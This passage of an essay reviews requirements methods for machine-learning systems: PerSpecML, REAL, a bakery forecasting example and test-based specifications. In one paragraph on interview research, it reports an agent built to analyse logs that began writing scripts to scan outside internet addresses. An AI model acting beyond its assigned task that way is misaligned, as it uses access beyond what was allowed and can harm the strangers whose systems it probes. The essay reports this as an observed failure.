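The baseline question could save the most money, because a simple rule might do nearly as well as a model. The list helps mainly by bringing in people who know things the data scientist doesn't. A shop assistant, for example, could quickly explain why Saturday's sales figures are misleading. But each concern on the list is only a heading, such as "completeness", so somebody still has to think of sell-outs.

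Romao, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, applied the checklist at EXA, a Brazilian cybersecurity company that wanted features to protect its users from online fraud. The team first specified the system with PerSpecML. It then turned the concerns into separate task lists for the data, the models and the ordinary software, and checked whether the data and models were feasible. Meanwhile, the software developers could keep working by using a stand-in that imitated the model's expected output. The model could then pass through several agreed levels of quality, each with its own metrics and acceptance criteria.

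The developers answered a questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed the company's business owner and the project leader. Participants found the approach useful for communication and for checking feasibility early, but they still had trouble turning the concerns into concrete tasks and estimating how long the machine-learning work would take. Kalinowski co-wrote both this study, which tested the approach, and the 2022 survey, which documented the problem it is meant to address.

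### REAL and the search for failures

In the REAL framework, which Bennaceur and colleagues developed, a team writes down its goals, builds a first version, and then repeats three steps:

1. Search for situations in which the system breaks a requirement, setting aside any that it was never meant to handle.
2. Group the failures and name the condition behind each group, which the framework calls an obstacle.
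3. Change the data, the model, the surrounding system or the requirements, and test again.

Suppose customers at one of the bakery's shops want 80 loaves on half the days and 120 on the other half. The bakery starts by baking 100, the average. Each month it retrains its model on the latest month's sales and bakes what the model predicts, which is the average number sold.

| Month | Loaves baked per day | Average sold | Average thrown away | Average number of customers turned away |
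|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 90 | 85 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 85 | 82.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 |

Each customer wants one loaf. The bakery's own figures look better every month. Waste halves each month, and so does the gap between forecast and sales, because that gap is the waste. The number of loaves baked will keep falling towards 80, at which point the shop will waste nothing and turn away 40 people on every busy day.

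In the first step of REAL, the team would simulate different kinds of days and find that the shop turns customers away whenever demand is high. The team would set aside the day when a power cut closed the shop. The obstacle is that the shop sells out before closing. Sales then don't reflect what customers wanted, so the domain assumption (K) is false.

The team could then correct the data by using the time of the last sale to estimate demand. If a shop sells its hundredth and last loaf at 3 p.m., by which time it normally makes five-sixths of its sales, customers probably wanted about 120. The team could also change the system, for example by baking extra on the day after a sell-out, or limit the forecasts to shops that rarely run out.

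The requirement may need revising as well. If a loaf costs €1 to make and sells for €3, the shop earns €180 a day by baking 120 loaves and €170 by baking 100, but it throws away 20 loaves on average instead of 10. A data scientist can work out this trade-off, but the owner has to decide whether an extra €10 a day is worth wasting 10 more loaves.

Bennaceur and colleagues tested REAL on their simulated braking system, trying several repairs for its failure to detect children:

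- A larger detection model scored 0.55 on a standard accuracy measure, up from 0.47, but the car still braked too late when pedestrians were close.
- Retraining the original model on 1,000 images of children cut collisions in the scenarios it had failed from 100% to zero in normal weather.
- Retraining on only 50 examples of failures made almost no difference.
- Braking gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85% cut collisions with children to 2 in 25 runs, without any retraining.

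They attribute the larger model's late braking to its slower processing, which took 7.2 milliseconds per image instead of 5.6. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because a car at 50 km/h travels only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds.

The retraining result is impressive, but it supports retraining more than it supports REAL. Any engineer who watched the car hit children might have added pictures of children to the training data without using REAL. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the framework's effect or compare it with another process. They also grouped the failures by hand and involved no outside stakeholders, so nobody had to negotiate over what counted as an acceptable failure, which would probably be the hard part in the bakery.

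### How researchers tested the methods

| Method | Test | Results after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| GR4ML | Case in healthcare | None reported by Trabelsi and colleagues |
| GORE-MLOps | One illustrative example | None reported by Yamani and colleagues |
| Yamani and colleagues' data goals | Two examples based on real projects, to see whether the model produced similar requirements | None |
| PerSpecML | Review within a research programme, two case-study projects, then questionnaires and interviews at EXA | None reported |
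| REAL | Simulated braking system | None |

These tests show that people can use the methods and, in PerSpecML's case, that they like them. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* also reports that the data science team behind the two case studies adopted PerSpecML, at first only for supervised learning. Adoption is better evidence than a questionnaire. But none of the reported results shows that a deployed system served its users or its buyer better because a team used one of these methods.

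Such a test would be expensive. Suppose a method raised the share of projects that succeed from 45% to 60%, a large improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 170 projects in each group, and they would have to follow all of them into use. They would also need a definition of success that did not depend on the specification, because otherwise the bakery's shrinking forecasts would count as a success.

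A smaller study could still be worthwhile. Researchers could give 30 teams the same business problem with a hidden false assumption, such as the sell-outs, have half of them use PerSpecML, and count how many teams in each half found the assumption. This would not measure results after deployment, but it would measure more than whether people liked the method.

### Specifying before the data are known

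Trabelsi and colleagues' April 2026 review suggests that most methods offer little help with choosing the machine-learning task, which is where the bakery went wrong. This was the only stage on which none of the 18 methods gave strong guidance. 28% gave strong guidance on framing the business problem, 11% on turning it into a decision or question, and 28% on specifying data. Fifteen of the 18 list a task or an algorithm among their outputs, so most require a team to produce one without explaining how.

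Of the 18 methods, the eight for project management cover the period before somebody has chosen the task, but most offer little help with choosing it. Trabelsi and colleagues say that this choice is outside the scope of the five methods from requirements engineering, although they give one of these, GR4ML, partial credit for helping with it. The two automation methods also assume that somebody has already formulated the problem. The ratings involve judgement, though a second researcher who independently rated six of the methods agreed completely on this stage.

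Many practitioners would reply that better guidance at this stage would be wasted, because nobody can know what to ask for until they have seen what the data or the model can do. Cannavale and colleagues provide the best recent evidence for this view. They describe a pattern in which a team scopes a need, builds an agent, watches how it behaves, and discovers requirements that nobody had stated. One interviewee's agent was supposed to analyse logs as an "analyst" but began writing scripts to scan outside internet addresses, which few people would have thought to forbid in advance. Another team reviewed its agent's failures and added a requirement that it avoid unfounded confidence, which delayed the release.

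The system prompt often serves as the requirements document in these projects. One interviewee saw writing it as a requirements decision, while another saw it as a technical tweak. This difference affects who gets consulted, since a customer would expect a say in a requirements decision but probably not in a technical tweak.

One exception was an interviewee with a small, well-defined project, who wrote a simple specification at the start and found it "pretty spot on". The study describes what teams do but doesn't compare how their systems turned out. It is hard to tell from interviews with developers whether a team that discovers its requirements late is responding sensibly to an unpredictable technology or skipped a conversation it could have had in the first week.

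One compromise is to write requirements as tests. Alenezi defines such a specification as a set of test cases, some measures and a threshold for each measure. A version of the system is acceptable if it meets every threshold. The team can change the model or the prompt as often as it likes while the tests stay the same, but the thresholds have to allow for luck. Suppose the team wants a system that is right at least 90% of the time, and no more than a 5% chance of accepting a worse one. With 100 test cases, it must demand at least 96 correct answers, because a system just below 90% would get 95 or more nearly 6% of the time.

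Another compromise is to agree in advance on what would reopen a decision. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest, for example, that a team should revisit its choice of method if it has too few labels, and ask whether the objective is feasible if the signal in the data is weak. Under a rule like this, the CarCorp team would have reconsidered what makes a good lead once its accuracy stayed near chance. Instead, it looked for more data to predict credit scores.

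Specifying the model in detail at the start is often a waste of time, because what is possible depends a good deal on the data. This argument is much weaker when applied to the goal. Teams can learn from failures only if somebody can see them. An agent that scans strangers' computers is an obvious failure, but a bakery's sales data don't show the customer who found the shelf empty and left, and Medicare's records contain no appeal from the patient who gave up after a refusal. Building and observing a system won't reveal such failures unless somebody has already decided to look for them.

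For the bakery, this would mean having staff note when the shelf runs empty and count the people who ask for bread after that. It would take a few minutes a day, but it has to start before the first forecast, because nobody can later count the customers who left.
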